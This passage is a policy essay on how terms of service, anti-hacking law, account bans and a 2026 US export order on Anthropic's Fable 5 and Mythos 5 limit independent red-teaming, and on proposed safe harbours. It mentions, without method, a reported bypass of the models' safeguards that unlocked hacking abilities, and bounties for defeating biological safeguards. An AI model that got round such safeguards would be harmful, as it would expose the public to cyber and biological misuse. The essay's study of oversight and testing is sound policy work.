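Perlmutter attributes the problem to the companies. Anyone who uses a closed model agrees to terms of service, which usually forbid what red-teamers do. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbour in 2024, found that the terms for popular systems prohibited many of the methods used in published research on model flaws. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms, or sue her.

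Terms of service are private rules, but the law can reinforce them. If a company can decide who is authorised to use its computers, a customer who breaches its terms might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. In 2021 the Supreme Court made that argument much harder by holding that a police officer had not broken the Act when he looked up a number plate for money in a database he was allowed to use. Companies still make such accusations. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have part of the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model to get the evidence.

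Longpre's team knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most. The team withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. The one case described in any detail is that of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the proposal. He reported that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. The company suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. He lost subscription fees each time, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

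This is thin evidence about how often companies punish researchers. The team said OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and the team's sample left out people who had never started such research or had been scared off it. The evidence that enforcement was unpredictable is better, because the team compared the published policies of seven companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. A researcher using one of the other companies' models could lose her account without learning why or being able to appeal.

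The uncertainty also influences which models people study. Most independent testing at the time was done on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and run without an account, or on OpenAI's, which were popular and easy to access. A closed model from a stricter company might have had fewer published flaws only because fewer outsiders had looked for them.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked companies to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to restore any closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, after which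 the company could not prevent publication.

A company can easily promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but how much that protects them depends on who decides whether they did. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research in 2024, though both reserved that decision to themselves. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have been relying on its opinion of her motives. The team wanted a standard under which she could defend her conduct in court.

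The promise about accounts is harder to keep because a tester and a criminal may send the same request, and a company's monitoring software has only the request to go on. The team suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access, with each university responsible for any misuse by its own people. Alternatively, the company could leave its monitoring unchanged and run a fair, visible appeals process for researchers it had blocked. Advance approval lets a researcher plan a long study, but the company could choose only friendly universities as partners, which is also a weakness of the British scheme for authorised testers. The team proposed that an American government programme that shares computing resources with researchers should help choose the partners.

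Critics might worry that attackers would use either promise to shield themselves. Longpre and colleagues replied that the protection would depend on what a person had done, judged afterwards, and that anything already illegal would stay illegal. This reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account access, because a company that has to wait before judging a user may leave a dangerous one with access in the meantime.

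Companies have since offered part of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the team thought the scope was still ambiguous. Developers have also begun paying outsiders to attack their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. Participants had to apply or be invited, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

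That was a sensible way to handle a prompt that could help someone make a biological weapon. But it is a poor substitute for independent research, because the company picks the testers, sets the question and controls what they may say about the answer. The tester gets the evidence but gives up her freedom to publish it, whereas a possession offence leaves her free to publish but bars her from holding the evidence.

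### How the government took two models offline

In June 2026 the American government showed that it too could cut off access to a closed model, through its export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week, while tightly limiting access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

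The order was a letter of 12 June in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

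Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The order also turned a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries into a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers.

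The term "foreign person" included people living in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so outside researchers in the United States lost access too. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, many American university teams would have had some members who were allowed to run the tests and others who weren't.

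Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption didn't mention Fable 5, which most independent testers would have used, so those testers had to wait for the wider permission that Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 1 July. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

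Red-teaming seems to have prompted all this. According to Mayer Brown, citing public reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, which gave them unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

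Independent researchers could have tested Anthropic's claim, which mattered most to the dispute, by giving the same task to Fable 5 and its rivals. They couldn't do so for nearly three weeks because the order kept Fable 5 offline. During that time, the public had to choose between trusting a company with a product to protect and trusting a government that had not disclosed its evidence.

If the safeguards had failed, three weeks offline was a small loss, and it would be hard to criticise officials for acting before outsiders had checked. The episode may still discourage reporting. A researcher who finds a serious flaw now has to consider that if she tells the government, everyone, including her, could lose access to the model before she finishes her study. A company has more reason to keep outsiders from looking for such flaws, or to make them sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

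In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. By Anthropic's description, the flaw reported in June would have fallen far short of that threshold, though the government might have described it differently. A hearing would at least have required officials to show a judge some evidence.

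The bill would also create a class of independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its most advanced models. They would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives. Registered evaluators would have a much more secure position than today's testers, whose access depends on a company's goodwill. The reported outline includes nothing similar for a university team that wants to test a model without registering, and the company's terms of service would still bind that team.
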